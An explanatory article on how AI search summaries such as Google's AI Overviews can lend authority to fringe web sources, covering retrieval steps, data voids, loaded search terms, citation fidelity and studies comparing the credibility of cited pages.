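# How Fringe Web Sources Gain Authority Through AI Search Summaries

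## From a list of links to a written answer

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes from web pages a search engine has found in response to a query, usually with links to those pages. The best known is Google's AI Overview, which appears above or among the ordinary search results. Chatbots that search the web, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, write similar answers. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model answers from retrieved documents instead of relying on its training alone. Cai (2026) reported that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Google's conversational search page, AI Mode, had passed 1 billion by July, Google's chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion users by late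 October. Among American teens and tweens, 75% use the AI answers in search results, according to a census by the family media group Common Sense Media (2026).

Suppose a parent types "how does electrosmog damage children's sleep" into a search engine. "Electrosmog" is a campaigners' word for the radio waves from phones and routers, though the parent may not know that campaigners use it. The wording also presupposes that the damage occurs. A loaded query is a search that presupposes a disputed claim or uses one side's vocabulary.

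In a list of links, the third result comes from the Quiet Air Alliance. The parent sees that name, a web address, the title "Electrosmog: What They Won't Tell You" and two lines of text. A national health agency appears just above it, and a shop selling radio-proof bedroom paint just below. Clicking the link opens an article with no named author, many capital letters and a banner for the same paint shop. All of these are credibility cues, meaning anything that helps a reader judge a source, such as its name, author, funding, tone, date, layout or the results listed near it.

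The summary might read: "Electrosmog can disturb children's sleep by lowering melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate the body clock. Keeping a regular bedtime also helps." A small link follows each sentence. The first sentence comes from the Alliance and the second from the health agency, but both are now in the same calm tone. The summary keeps the Alliance's claim and vocabulary, but moves its name behind a link and leaves out the title, the capital letters and the paint shop.

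Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, describe this as a shift from navigation, in which people choose among sources, to synthesis, in which they read a single answer "delivered in one voice". They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that AI Overviews had spread from 7 countries to 229. In their account, comparison was part of the older kind of search, since people opened several tabs, looked for an author's credentials and checked dates. This may overstate how much the average person checked, as many never opened a second tab. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, review earlier research on web credibility, including work by Metzger and Flanagin on why people fall back on mental shortcuts when checking a source takes effort. But even people who relied on shortcuts could use cues from the list of links, such as a site's name or an odd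 result next to it.

The Alliance's site is a fringe source, meaning a site or document whose central claims most specialists in the subject reject. Its central claim is that everyday radio signals make people ill, which most researchers in radiation and health reject. An apologist page is written to defend a discredited or widely condemned position, such as a study that a journal has retracted. It may appear on a respectable newspaper's site and get every date right. It is distinguished by its purpose, which a reader can seldom identify from one sentence taken from it.

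### How a page becomes part of an answer

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes the usual model of these systems, taken from Aggarwal and colleagues. A language model converts the user's query q into a set of search queries Q′ = {q₁, …, qₙ}. A search engine returns web sources S = {s₁, …, sₘ}, typically the top k results for each query. The system condenses each source into a summary, giving Sum = {Sum₁, …, Sumₘ}, and a language model writes the answer r from Sum while citing S. Because the model writes from the summaries and not the linked pages, a credibility cue left out of Sum cannot affect r. Commercial systems differ in detail and add steps before and after this core.

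Google first decides whether to show a summary at all, a step that a plain list of links does not need. It told website owners in 2025 that AI Overviews appear only when its systems judge them "additive to classic Search", and that often they do not appear. A year earlier, 9to5Google reported, the company said that it aimed not to show them for hard news and had refined the triggers for health. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that Google does not publish its criteria. In the paper's data, questions brought up an AI Overview nearly seven times as often as other queries, so the parent's "how does" wording tends to produce one. Google says that its confidence in the quality of the response also counts, but the parent sees only whether a summary appears. A missing summary might mean a sensitive topic, weak sources or a question that ordinary links answer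 well enough.

Next the system rewrites the query. Google's guide for website owners calls this "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. For someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might also search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". For the parent, it might search for "electrosmog melatonin children" and "reduce electrosmog bedroom", which both repeat the campaigners' word. Or it might try "does Wi-Fi affect sleep", which drops the presupposition and would bring back rather different pages. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) notes in a review of rewriting methods that what goes to the retrieval system can differ materially from what the user typed. The parent still judges the answer against the original question, although some of the pages came back for other questions. Users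 also now give the system more wording to carry over. Pichai said in October 2026 that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

Rewriting a question can also cause a search to miss good pages. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared original questions with the fan-out queries of six language models and measured the share of known correct pages that each found. On the 809 questions common to all six models, the original wording did better than every model's queries, by 6.92 to 12.77 percentage points. With Gemma3-27B, the share fell from 84.4% to 71.6%; the generated queries did worse on 43.1% of questions and better on 8.0%. The study used the generated queries in place of the original question, whereas Google describes fan-out as a way to fetch additional results, so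 its losses may be smaller.

Google writes that its core ranking systems find the pages for its AI answers. A page is eligible if it is in the index and allowed to appear in results with a snippet, and if its site is included in the generative features. None of these conditions concerns whether specialists accept what is on the page. That is left to the ranking and spam systems, which at this stage have better evidence than any reader, such as the pattern of links to a site from the rest of the web. But for some search terms there are few reliable pages to rank, which researchers call a data void. The evidence these systems use also may not reach the model that writes the answer. A search service that supplies results to other developers' AI systems returns each result's address, title and snippet, according to *Source attribution*, a note by the company behind the Brave search engine. A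 model working from those three might recognise the Alliance's name, but it would get no explanation of why the page ranked third.

When a written answer replaces a list of links, the reader no longer sees each source alongside the other results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains AI Overviews cited were absent from the first page of results for the same query, so the list underneath a summary is an imperfect guide to which results appeared near its sources.

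The system then has to extract text from the pages. Xu and colleagues did the same to compare AI Overviews with their sources, and their method suggests what tends to be lost. Their software isolated the main body of each article, removed headers, footers and navigation menus, and converted the rest to plain text. This process would remove the slogan, the "Shop" tab and probably the banner for the paint from the Alliance's page, though Google's own systems may keep more. The capital letters would remain at this stage, as would a sentence such as "we are parents fighting the telecoms industry", if the main text has one.

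Such a sentence is unlikely to be among the passages selected. A model can take in only so much text for each answer, so the system reranks the material and keeps what seems most useful for the query. *Scoring With the Engine* cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues in which running several queries found more of the relevant documents, but reranking and limits on text length could erase the gain. A passage on how electrosmog lowers melatonin matches the parent's question almost word for word, while the health agency's paragraph on "radiofrequency fields" shares hardly a word with it. Google says that its systems understand synonyms and general meaning, which should help the agency, but the agency's paragraph addresses whether there is an effect, and the parent asked how the effect works.

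The model then writes the answer. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), a paper on defending AI search against manipulative web pages, prints a prompt of the kind researchers use for this step. It calls for an answer "written by an expert using an unbiased and journalistic tone", based only on the supplied search results, with a citation after every sentence. This is sensible style advice, but applied to the Alliance's passage, it makes a campaigner's sentence sound like an expert's. The prompt also requires the answer to be correct, but taken literally, it leaves the model nothing to check against except the other results. The paper's version then instructs the model to judge each source's reliability before citing it, and to keep doubtful ones as "fallback or secondary evidence". A system can therefore write in a neutral tone without treating all its sources as equally reliable.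 The prompt comes from a research paper, and Google's instructions to its own model may be quite different.

Last, the system attaches citations, which restore some of the cues. The median AI Overview in Xu and colleagues' data had eight references. In May, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced that Google would put more links right beside the relevant text, show the name of a site or the title of a page when a desktop user hovers over a link, and add a creator's or community's name to links to online discussions. In October, Google introduced clearer links and more context about sources (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*) and a test of clickable creator and publisher names in video results (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*). Google also puts a "Preferred" label on publishers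 the user has chosen and a "Highly Cited" label on original reporting that other outlets often refer to, according to Android Central's *Google is giving a big credibility upgrade to AI overviews in Search*. These changes are improvements, and a parent who hovers over the link will see the name "Quiet Air Alliance". But the hover preview only works on a desktop, and an admirer of the Alliance could choose it as a "Preferred" source. Common Sense Media objects that Google presents some sources as equal in authority to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, and leaves children to work out the difference.

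A link lets readers check a claim, but Biswas and Lin note that it does not establish that the page supports the claim. They separate "verification signifiers", words such as "research" or "experts" that suggest evidence, from material a reader can actually inspect. In logs of chatbot conversations, they found broad attribution language in 31.9% of the answers they analysed and a written-out web address in 1.33%. The gap is probably narrower in AI search summaries, because the logs cover writing help and many other uses besides search, and some saved records have lost their links. Google addresses the accuracy of links separately in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported as new in November. It covers how the company chooses the pages it links to, how it checks responses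 and links for accuracy, and what publishers can do when it misattributes their content.

### Who decides that a source is fringe

"Fringe" is a judgment, and on a narrow question the natural judges are the specialists, through their reviews, professional statements and published criticism. This works well only when they largely agree. If they are split, "fringe" is the wrong word for the smaller camp. A consensus can also change, and outside movements tend to dispute who counts as a specialist. The Alliance, for example, may well have its own panel of doctors.

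Specialists can't review every page on the web, so large studies use rating services. Xu and colleagues use PC1, a score from Lin and colleagues that combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings of news sites into one number between 0 and 1. (PC1 is the first principal component of those ratings, roughly the single scale that captures most of what they have in common.) Reuters scores 1.000 and the New York Times 0.859. The index covers 11,520 domains, but only 60.4% of the references in AI Overviews had a score. Most of the rest were social platforms and companies' own sites, and a small campaign site could easily be missing too. A domain's score also applies equally to its best and worst pages. Facebook scores 0.407, for example, while its news section, which has its own entry, scores 0.833.

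The choice of rating may change the result. Using PC1, Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible domains than the first page of ordinary results. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that sorts outlets into categories, and found that AI search cites more low-credibility sources than traditional search does. The two teams also used different queries in different years, which may explain some of the difference. Anyone who calls a source fringe or reliable should say whose rating they are using.

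### Reliable, supported, true

People often run together three questions about a sentence in a summary. Is the source reliable? Does the cited page support the sentence? (This property is citation fidelity.) Is the sentence true? The answers can come apart, as in these two invented sentences:

- "Wi-Fi routers emit ionising radiation", with a link to the Quiet Air Alliance, whose page makes exactly that claim: unreliable source, supported, false.
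- "Wi-Fi routers emit radio waves", with a link to a health agency's page that deals only with power lines: reliable source, unsupported, true.

Real summaries have a similar mix of problems. Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview stating that tickets for the Coachella 2026 festival were available on the site AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, though the tickets may still have been available there. Another Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although the cited material said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering lunar orbit. The cited pages also disagreed on the release year of the film *Good Grief*, with The Hollywood Reporter giving 2023 and Netflix 2024. Both are respectable sources, and a summary could have cited either one faithfully.

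Across their whole sample, Xu and colleagues found that source quality and citation fidelity were largely independent. A search engine could therefore cite only excellent sites and still misreport them. It could also pass a strict citation check while repeating the Quiet Air Alliance's fringe claims word for word.

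## Data voids and loaded search terms

A search engine can only rank pages that exist. In *Making Sense of Data Voids* (Data & Society, 2024), danah boyd recalled noticing in 2016, along with Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, that people were exploiting this limit. Forum users were discussing how to capture search terms that hardly anyone else used, and conspiracy theorists and supplement sellers, among others, were building networks of pages around such terms. Golebiewski named these gaps "data voids". Google prefers "information gap", which boyd attributes to the original name coming from a Microsoft employee. Search engines at the time never displayed a message that there was too little information on a subject, because their designers had built them to return something.

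*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One harmless example is "Harrold-Oklaunion", the name of a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Most results on its first page were weather, property and directory pages that software produces for every town in the country. Anyone who wrote new pages about the place, with a little search engine optimisation, could probably get them listed there too. A first-page position matters because fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second page.

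A page that fills a data void may also stay at the top of the results for a long time. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not appeared on the web before. The blogger Anil Dash beat the professionals with a single post that his readers linked to, and it was still the top result 15 years later.

### Five types of void

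The 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* sorts data voids into five types: breaking news, strategic new terms, outdated terms, fragmented concepts and problematic queries.

A breaking news void opens when many people suddenly search for something that nobody has yet written about. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that few people had looked up before. When searches spike and there is little to show, Google draws fresh material from Twitter and Reddit, according to Data & Society's *The Fragmentation of Truth*. Far-right users posted there to link the gunman to Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, and within hours they had influenced the first page of results. Newsweek then ran the headline "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders, According to Far-Right Media". The results page cut off the last few words, so a list of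 links could also separate a claim from its source.

Strategic new terms are phrases that manipulators create, surround with their own pages and then push into the mainstream. "Crisis actor" comes close, although the term is older. EC, Copeland and colleagues (2020) explain in *The spike and the long tail* that it meant someone who plays a victim in emergency training, until conspiracy theorists applied it to real victims after the 2012 school shooting at Sandy Hook. In February 2018 CNN interviewed David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that he could deny being a crisis actor. Many viewers looked the term up and, according to the 2019 report quoted by Nieman Lab, found conspiracy pages that had been there for years. EC and colleagues think that people searching at the peak would almost certainly have seen accurate pages, because outlets such as Vox and USA Today were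 already debunking the story. But their timeline shows when articles were published, and they had no record of what Google displayed.

Outdated terms are terms that writers abandon before searchers do. EC and colleagues give "social justice warrior" as an example. Fragmented concepts are subjects that rival vocabularies split into separate sets of pages, as with "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles". Problematic queries are disturbing questions, such as "did the Holocaust happen?", that have returned bad results for years and will continue to until better pages outrank them. Golebiewski and boyd consider outdated terms and problematic queries much easier for a search engine to handle than strategic terms or breaking news.

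### Dylann Roof and the Holocaust query

Dylann Roof murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In his manifesto he traced his racism to a Google search. After reading Wikipedia's article on the Trayvon Martin case, he typed "black on white crime", and the first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Golebiewski and boyd call this a classic data void, because nobody outside white supremacist circles had made websites using the phrase. After the murders, journalists wrote about the search, and their articles entered the results. White nationalists then moved on to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

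The account of the search is Roof's own, and a murderer's explanation of himself deserves some suspicion. In the 2024 essay, boyd also warns against simple stories about media effects, since lonely or disillusioned people are more open to recruitment by all sorts of groups. But the observation about who used the phrase does not depend on Roof's honesty. (The five types are less tidy than they look. The 2018 paper treats Roof's phrase as a problematic search term, while EC and colleagues file it under strategic terms.)

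The Holocaust query failed in a different way, since reliable pages on the subject were available. In December 2016 the Guardian reported that Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from Stormfront, a neo-Nazi site, titled "Top 10 reasons why the Holocaust didn't happen". Roberts (2016) noted in *A Top Google Result for the Holocaust Is Now a White Supremacist* that the search was not obscure, since Google offered to complete the phrase for anyone who typed "did the hol". A search for "holocaust" alone returned Wikipedia and academic sites. One Twitter user reported that even the full question returned Wikipedia's article on Holocaust denial and a Holocaust museum right after the neo-Nazi page.

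Google first replied that it removed results only in very limited cases, such as illegal content. Eight days later it told Fortune (2016) that it had improved its algorithm to show more credible pages. Search Engine Land's *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged of denial* reported that Stormfront fell to second place behind the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and left the first page within days. Google had not banned the site, and credible pages already existed to replace it. Reranking would have done much less for Roof's search, which had few such pages to promote.

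### How wording selects pages

A search engine matches a page to a query using the page's words and title, the text of links to it, and the behaviour of earlier users. All of these tend to help the side whose vocabulary the searcher uses. Campaigners put "electrosmog" in their titles and in the links between their sites, and their supporters click on the results. Critics often avoid the word because using it can seem to concede that electrosmog exists, and radiation scientists usually write about "radiofrequency exposure" instead.

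Suppose that the web holds 1,000 pages on household radio waves and health. The counts below are invented.

| Pages | Reliable | Fringe | Reliable share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All pages on the subject | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Pages containing "radiofrequency exposure" | 600 | 15 | 98% |
| Pages containing "electrosmog" | 20 | 80 | 20% |

If a simple search engine returns only pages that contain the search term, in random order, the neutral wording yields 9.8 reliable pages in the top ten on average. The loaded wording yields two. The general rule is:

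odds of a reliable result = (R / F) × (r / f)

Here R and F are the numbers of reliable and fringe pages on the subject, and r and f are the shares of each that contain the term. Reliable pages on the subject outnumber fringe pages nine to one, but among pages containing "electrosmog" the ratio is 9 × (0.022 / 0.80) = 0.25, or one reliable page for every four fringe ones. A summary written from only the top three results would have no reliable source about half the time (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 ≈ 0.51).

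Real search engines can do better than random ranking. Twenty reliable pages contain "electrosmog", so an engine that put trusted sites first could fill the top ten with them. An engine that recognised "electrosmog" as another name for radiofrequency exposure could also reach the other 880. But if only three reliable pages on the subject existed, no ranking method could fill the top ten with reliable pages.

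Golebiewski and boyd define data voids by search term, so a void can occur because there are too few pages on the subject or because good pages use different words from the searcher's. A search engine can fix a mismatch in wording by itself, but a shortage lasts until someone writes the missing pages. Golebiewski and boyd similarly point out that if bad results are deleted without good material to replace them, new bad pages can easily take their place. Bulk publishers such as the pro-Russian Pravda network can supply bad pages faster than specialists can write good ones.

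### Searching in order to check

People who want to check a claim often search for it in the claim's own words. Sociologist Francesca Tripodi's *Searching for Alternative Facts* (2018) describes this behavior in two Republican groups in Virginia, one for women and one for college students, that she observed in 2017. Members distrusted the mainstream press and compared its reports with original speeches and documents, a practice Tripodi traces to Bible study and calls "scriptural inference". Everyone she asked about doing their own research began with Google, and they often typed in exact phrases. One woman, Sarah, seemed to assume that no other point of view existed if her results didn't include one.

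Tripodi then tried some phrases herself. President Trump had called for American football players who knelt during the national anthem to be fired, and people were arguing over whether the protests had reduced the NFL's audience. In January 2018, a search for "NFL ratings down" returned headlines saying that viewing had fallen, while "NFL ratings up" returned headlines saying that fans were still supporting the league. Adding a number to a search could also change the results. Republican campaigners accused Ralph Northam, the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia, of approving $1.4 million for a fake Chinese company. A search for "Northam Fake Chinese Company" returned a local newspaper and a fact-checking site, but adding "1.4 million", a figure from the attack advertisements, returned Republican-leaning pages.

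Tripodi ran only a few searches and could not rule out the influence of her own search history. She also studied only conservatives, though she argues that people of other views use Google in much the same way. Television ratings are hardly a data void, since plenty of ordinary news outlets report them. People coin some of the phrases that divide readers deliberately. Tripodi's slides, *WiDS Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), use the term "keyword curation" for creating phrases to match an ideological dialect. Her examples include "collusion delusion". The Benton Institute's *How ‘Googling it’ can send conservatives down secret rabbit holes of alternative* reports that the television host Tucker Carlson used the phrase and that, according to Tripodi, the mainstream media did not.

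*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on how searching online to check a news article affects belief in it. The experiments ran in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021 and used popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated each article as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. In the first experiment, the team encouraged a random group of participants to search online before judging the articles. This group was 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

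In the second experiment, participants judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large three to six months later, although the researchers had thought it might fade once fact-checks had time to appear. It was also similar for articles about COVID-19.

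The effect was larger in the fifth experiment, at 10.7 points, and the researchers also recorded what Google returned. When people searched about false articles, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the top ten, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief rose among participants whose results were at least 10% unreliable, but not among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the data-void theory but does not prove it, because the researchers did not assign search results at random, and people who get bad results may differ in other ways.

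Some of those differences lay in what they typed. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, a habit more common among people with weaker digital skills. Of these queries, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the rest. Part of that gap arises because pasting a headline finds the article itself, but with the original article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches about it, 63% of those containing that phrase returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered". This real case shows the same pattern as the invented electrosmog example, although the data come from a single article.

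Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, especially those from low-quality sites, so it may have increased belief in false articles partly because people find any apparent corroboration persuasive. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When the team kept only articles that would still have been rated false if any one fact-checker had changed their rating, the main result was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect among 104 people, who rated misleading videos less credible after searching. Reliable pages may already have rebutted those videos, whereas Aslett and colleagues mostly chose articles a few days old, but their follow-up months later shows that this can explain only part of the difference.

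### Warnings about poor results

For a time, Google warned people about some data voids. When its systems had low confidence in the overall quality of the results, a banner above them said that some might not have reliable information on the topic. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for these banners using 1.4 million queries that people had shared as links on social media. They found them on 301 queries (0.021%) in October 2023, on 0.015% in March 2024, and on none in September 2024. The average quality of the sites in the results had barely changed, so the team suspects that Google dropped the banner around August.

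The banners were also inconsistent. In June 2024 the researchers repeated those 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. The banner appeared every time for 40 queries, some of the time for 90, and never for 166. The remaining five returned no results. "Mrna prions", which consistently brought up anti-vaccine material, got a warning 56 times out of 73. The banner never appeared on searches that used special commands, such as one restricting the results to a single site. Someone could therefore share a link to a search for "covid vaccine detox site:naturalnews.com", which returns only pages from a site with a quality score of zero, and nobody who clicked it would see a warning.

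Robertson and colleagues also estimated how many banners there should have been. They counted a page of results as low quality if its sites averaged 0.5 or less on the ratings of Lin and colleagues, the source of the PC1 score. Between 0.63% and 0.83% of queries returned low-quality pages, and in the first wave Google had put its banner on only about one in 220 of those pages. But most of the pages that did have a banner averaged above 0.5, so something besides average site quality was evidently triggering the banners.

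These numbers also suggest that data voids are uncommon. Even among searches that people were encouraging each other to run, fewer than one in a hundred returned results this poor. The sample does not represent ordinary searching, and only 0.1% of its queries contained a word from the team's list of conspiracy terms. More than a third of the results pages in the first wave contained no rated site outside social media, so some voids may not have been counted.

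Robertson and colleagues did not test AI search summaries, and they call for research on search engines built on language models. A banner suits a list of results because it warns readers to choose carefully among them, but in a summary the system has already chosen. The system could put a similar warning in the summary or show no summary. A warning based on the typed query might also miss the problem, since query fan-out fetches pages for other queries too. And if Google decides whether to show a summary using a confidence signal as unstable as the one behind the banners, a loaded query could get a summary at one time and none later the same day.

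### Rocks and glue

In May 2024, soon after Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, users shared screenshots of strange answers, including one that recommended eating between one and three rocks a day. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the answer was real and traced it to The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post explaining the errors, said that almost nobody had searched "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that few pages took the question seriously, a shortage it called a data void. A company that makes geological software had republished the satire on its site, and the AI Overview "faithfully linked" to it.

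Google's post blames joking or "troll-y" posts on discussion forums for the advice to put glue on pizza so that the cheese sticks. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* applied the data-void explanation to this advice too, but the web has many serious pages about pizza. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the glue answer still sometimes appeared.

Missing pages do not fully explain even the rocks query. A medical page on swallowed objects would have answered the underlying question, but it would not have given the recommended number of rocks that the query asked for. Searches for national IQ figures may have the same difficulty, since a specialist who rejects such figures has little reason to publish a rival table. In the Holocaust and "engineered famine" cases, reliable pages were easy to find with slightly different wording. Calling all of these cases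 data voids suggests that the web lacked the pages, but in several of them the search engine already had the pages and did not retrieve them.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and on forum posts that might give misleading advice. It also said that many of the screenshots were fake, and that it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene answers and is not an error rate. The filters work better against jokes than against sincere fringe claims. The Quiet Air Alliance's page is neither satire nor a forum post, and a parent's question about electrosmog and sleep is not nonsense. Of the changes Google listed, further limits on when AI Overviews appear for health queries are the most likely to stop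 that summary.

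## When a summary appears and which pages it cites

A limit on health summaries protects the parent only if Google applies it to the parent's query. The measured rate of AI Overviews varies widely with the queries researchers choose. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) got one for 51.5% of a sample of 5,000 real users' queries in December 2025. Aral and colleagues found a rate of 67% in the United States in 2025, up from 42% a year earlier, but two-thirds of their queries were questions.

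Trending queries are mostly short. Two-word queries, the most common kind in Xu and colleagues' sample, produced a summary 3.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for queries of six words or more. Questions produced one 64.7% of the time, and other queries 9.5%. The rate was 84.3% for "how" questions, 73.4% for "why" questions and 47.9% for "who" questions. When Grossman and colleagues rewrote 1,000 questions as bare keywords, the rate fell only from 86.2% to 76.5%, so most of the gap between questions and other trending queries must come from what people want to know when they ask questions. The parent's "how does electrosmog damage children's sleep", a six-word request for an explanation, would probably get a summary whether typed as a question or as keywords.

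How often a summary appears also depends on the subject. In Xu and colleagues' sample, summaries appeared for 7.5% of politics queries, 26.6% of health queries, 39.9% of science queries and 46.1% of hobby queries. Google says that it holds summaries back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", which seems to explain the low rate for politics. But Google seems to hold back more on new topics than on political ones. When Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up, was known for, 93.8% of the questions got a summary. Only 8.1% of their trending queries did, with a rate of 4.8% for topics less than five days old and 12.7% for older ones. The form of the queries may also contribute to this gap, since the Congress queries were full questions about a named person and trending queries are short phrases.

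Rates for health queries vary in the same way. The 26.6% figure comes from only 278 trending queries. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with physicians' marking criteria. The questions had a median length of 31 words, and 96.4% of them produced an AI Overview in September 2026. People who write out their symptoms in full can expect a summary nearly every time.

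### Withholding as a safeguard

Google can stop a summary from repeating a fringe claim by not writing one, and for a time it seems to have done this for Covid. Aral and colleagues found summaries on 1% of Covid queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. The rate for health queries in general was already 51% in 2024, so Google had evidently treated Covid differently. Readers in 2025 had no way of knowing that this safeguard was gone. Aral and colleagues write that the change came almost overnight, and they attribute it to an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2025 against government pressure on platforms over misinformation. But they took their measurements about ten months apart, so they cannot date the change to a week or even a season. Only 74 of their queries mentioned Covid, and although the increase is too large to dismiss, its cause is a guess.

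Withholding a summary makes most sense when the facts do not exist yet. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua on the day of the fight, before it had taken place, and an AI Overview named Paul. Of the several pages it cited, only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won. Withholding the summary for a few hours would have prevented the mistake. Withholding helps less with a subject like electrosmog, where reliable pages that use the searcher's word could remain scarce for years.

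It also sends the reader back to the list of links, which keeps the sources' names and titles in view but may contain the same fringe pages. Experiments by Aslett and colleagues showed that people who search through poor results can end up believing more falsehoods. On the pages where Xu and colleagues found an AI Overview, 49.9% of the ordinary links led to platforms where anyone can post, such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of the summaries' citations.

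Filtering out summaries would also remove good answers. Agnoli and colleagues urge Google to turn summaries off, or refer people to a doctor, when a health question becomes too complex or risky. They have grounds for concern. In 2,065 cases, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the summaries made at least one. But their high-risk group combined possible emergencies with questions that needed a detailed answer. On possible emergencies, summaries recommended care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time. Where physicians had named a claim to avoid, 13.0% of the emergency summaries made such a claim, compared with 35.4% of the summaries for questions that needed detail. A filter that removed every high-risk summary would therefore remove the most dependable ones along with the worst, and some people with chest pain would have to look elsewhere for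 the advice to call an ambulance.

Any such filter also has to recognise the subject. It might not identify "electrosmog" as a health term, since most doctors never use the word. People who get no AI Overview can still ask a chatbot the same question.

Google's system sometimes shows a summary that cites nothing, which is worse than showing no summary, because readers can't find even the name of a source. Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 9.4% of the summaries, and the share rose from 6.4% for low-risk questions to 17.6% for high-risk ones. The pattern was much weaker among short, single questions, where 5.8% of summaries lacked citations. Aral and colleagues found references in only half of the Covid summaries, compared with 92% of the others.

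Google is fairly consistent about which queries get a summary, unlike with its old warning banners. Xu and colleagues found that when a query trended again on a later day, the outcome (summary or no summary) was the same in 95.9% of comparisons. If Google showed summaries at random, at the overall rate of 13.7%, the outcomes would match about 76% of the time.

### The dispute over source credibility

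Xu and colleagues found, contrary to Aral and colleagues, that AI Overviews cite more credible sites than ordinary search returns. The cited sites had an average PC1 credibility score of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of results. The cited sites scored higher in all 19 subject categories, though in three of the smallest the difference could have been due to chance.

Agnoli and colleagues then examined individual pages instead of whole sites. They used two checklists for health websites, one from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and one called HONcode, to check whether each page had, for example, a qualified author, references, a date and a disclosure of interests. Cited pages did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria and about equally well on the other two.

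| Study | Queries | Ordinary results used for comparison | Measure | Pages cited by AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Mixed, two-thirds questions | First page | Media Bias/Fact Check classes | Worse |
| Grossman and colleagues | Questions about politicians | First page | Media Bias/Fact Check classes | Slightly worse |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, half of them sports | Every link on the first page | PC1 score | Better |
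| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Top five | Six page-level criteria | Slightly worse on four |

The rating scale is an obvious suspect, but it cannot explain the whole dispute. When Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores for factual reporting, the summaries still led, by 0.696 to 0.590. The choice of ordinary results matters more. Xu and colleagues counted every link on the first page, which works out at about 32 per search, far more than the classic ten. They also compared the summaries with only the highest results:

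| Ordinary results counted | Mean score, AI Overview | Mean score, ordinary results |
|---|---:|---:|
| First only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

(The summaries' average changes slightly between rows because each row includes only searches with a rated link in both the summary and the results it is compared with.) Someone who always clicked the first result would have reached slightly better sites than the summary cited, but someone who read the whole page of results would have seen much worse ones. Agnoli and colleagues' result for the top five fits this pattern, and the two studies conflict less than their headlines imply.

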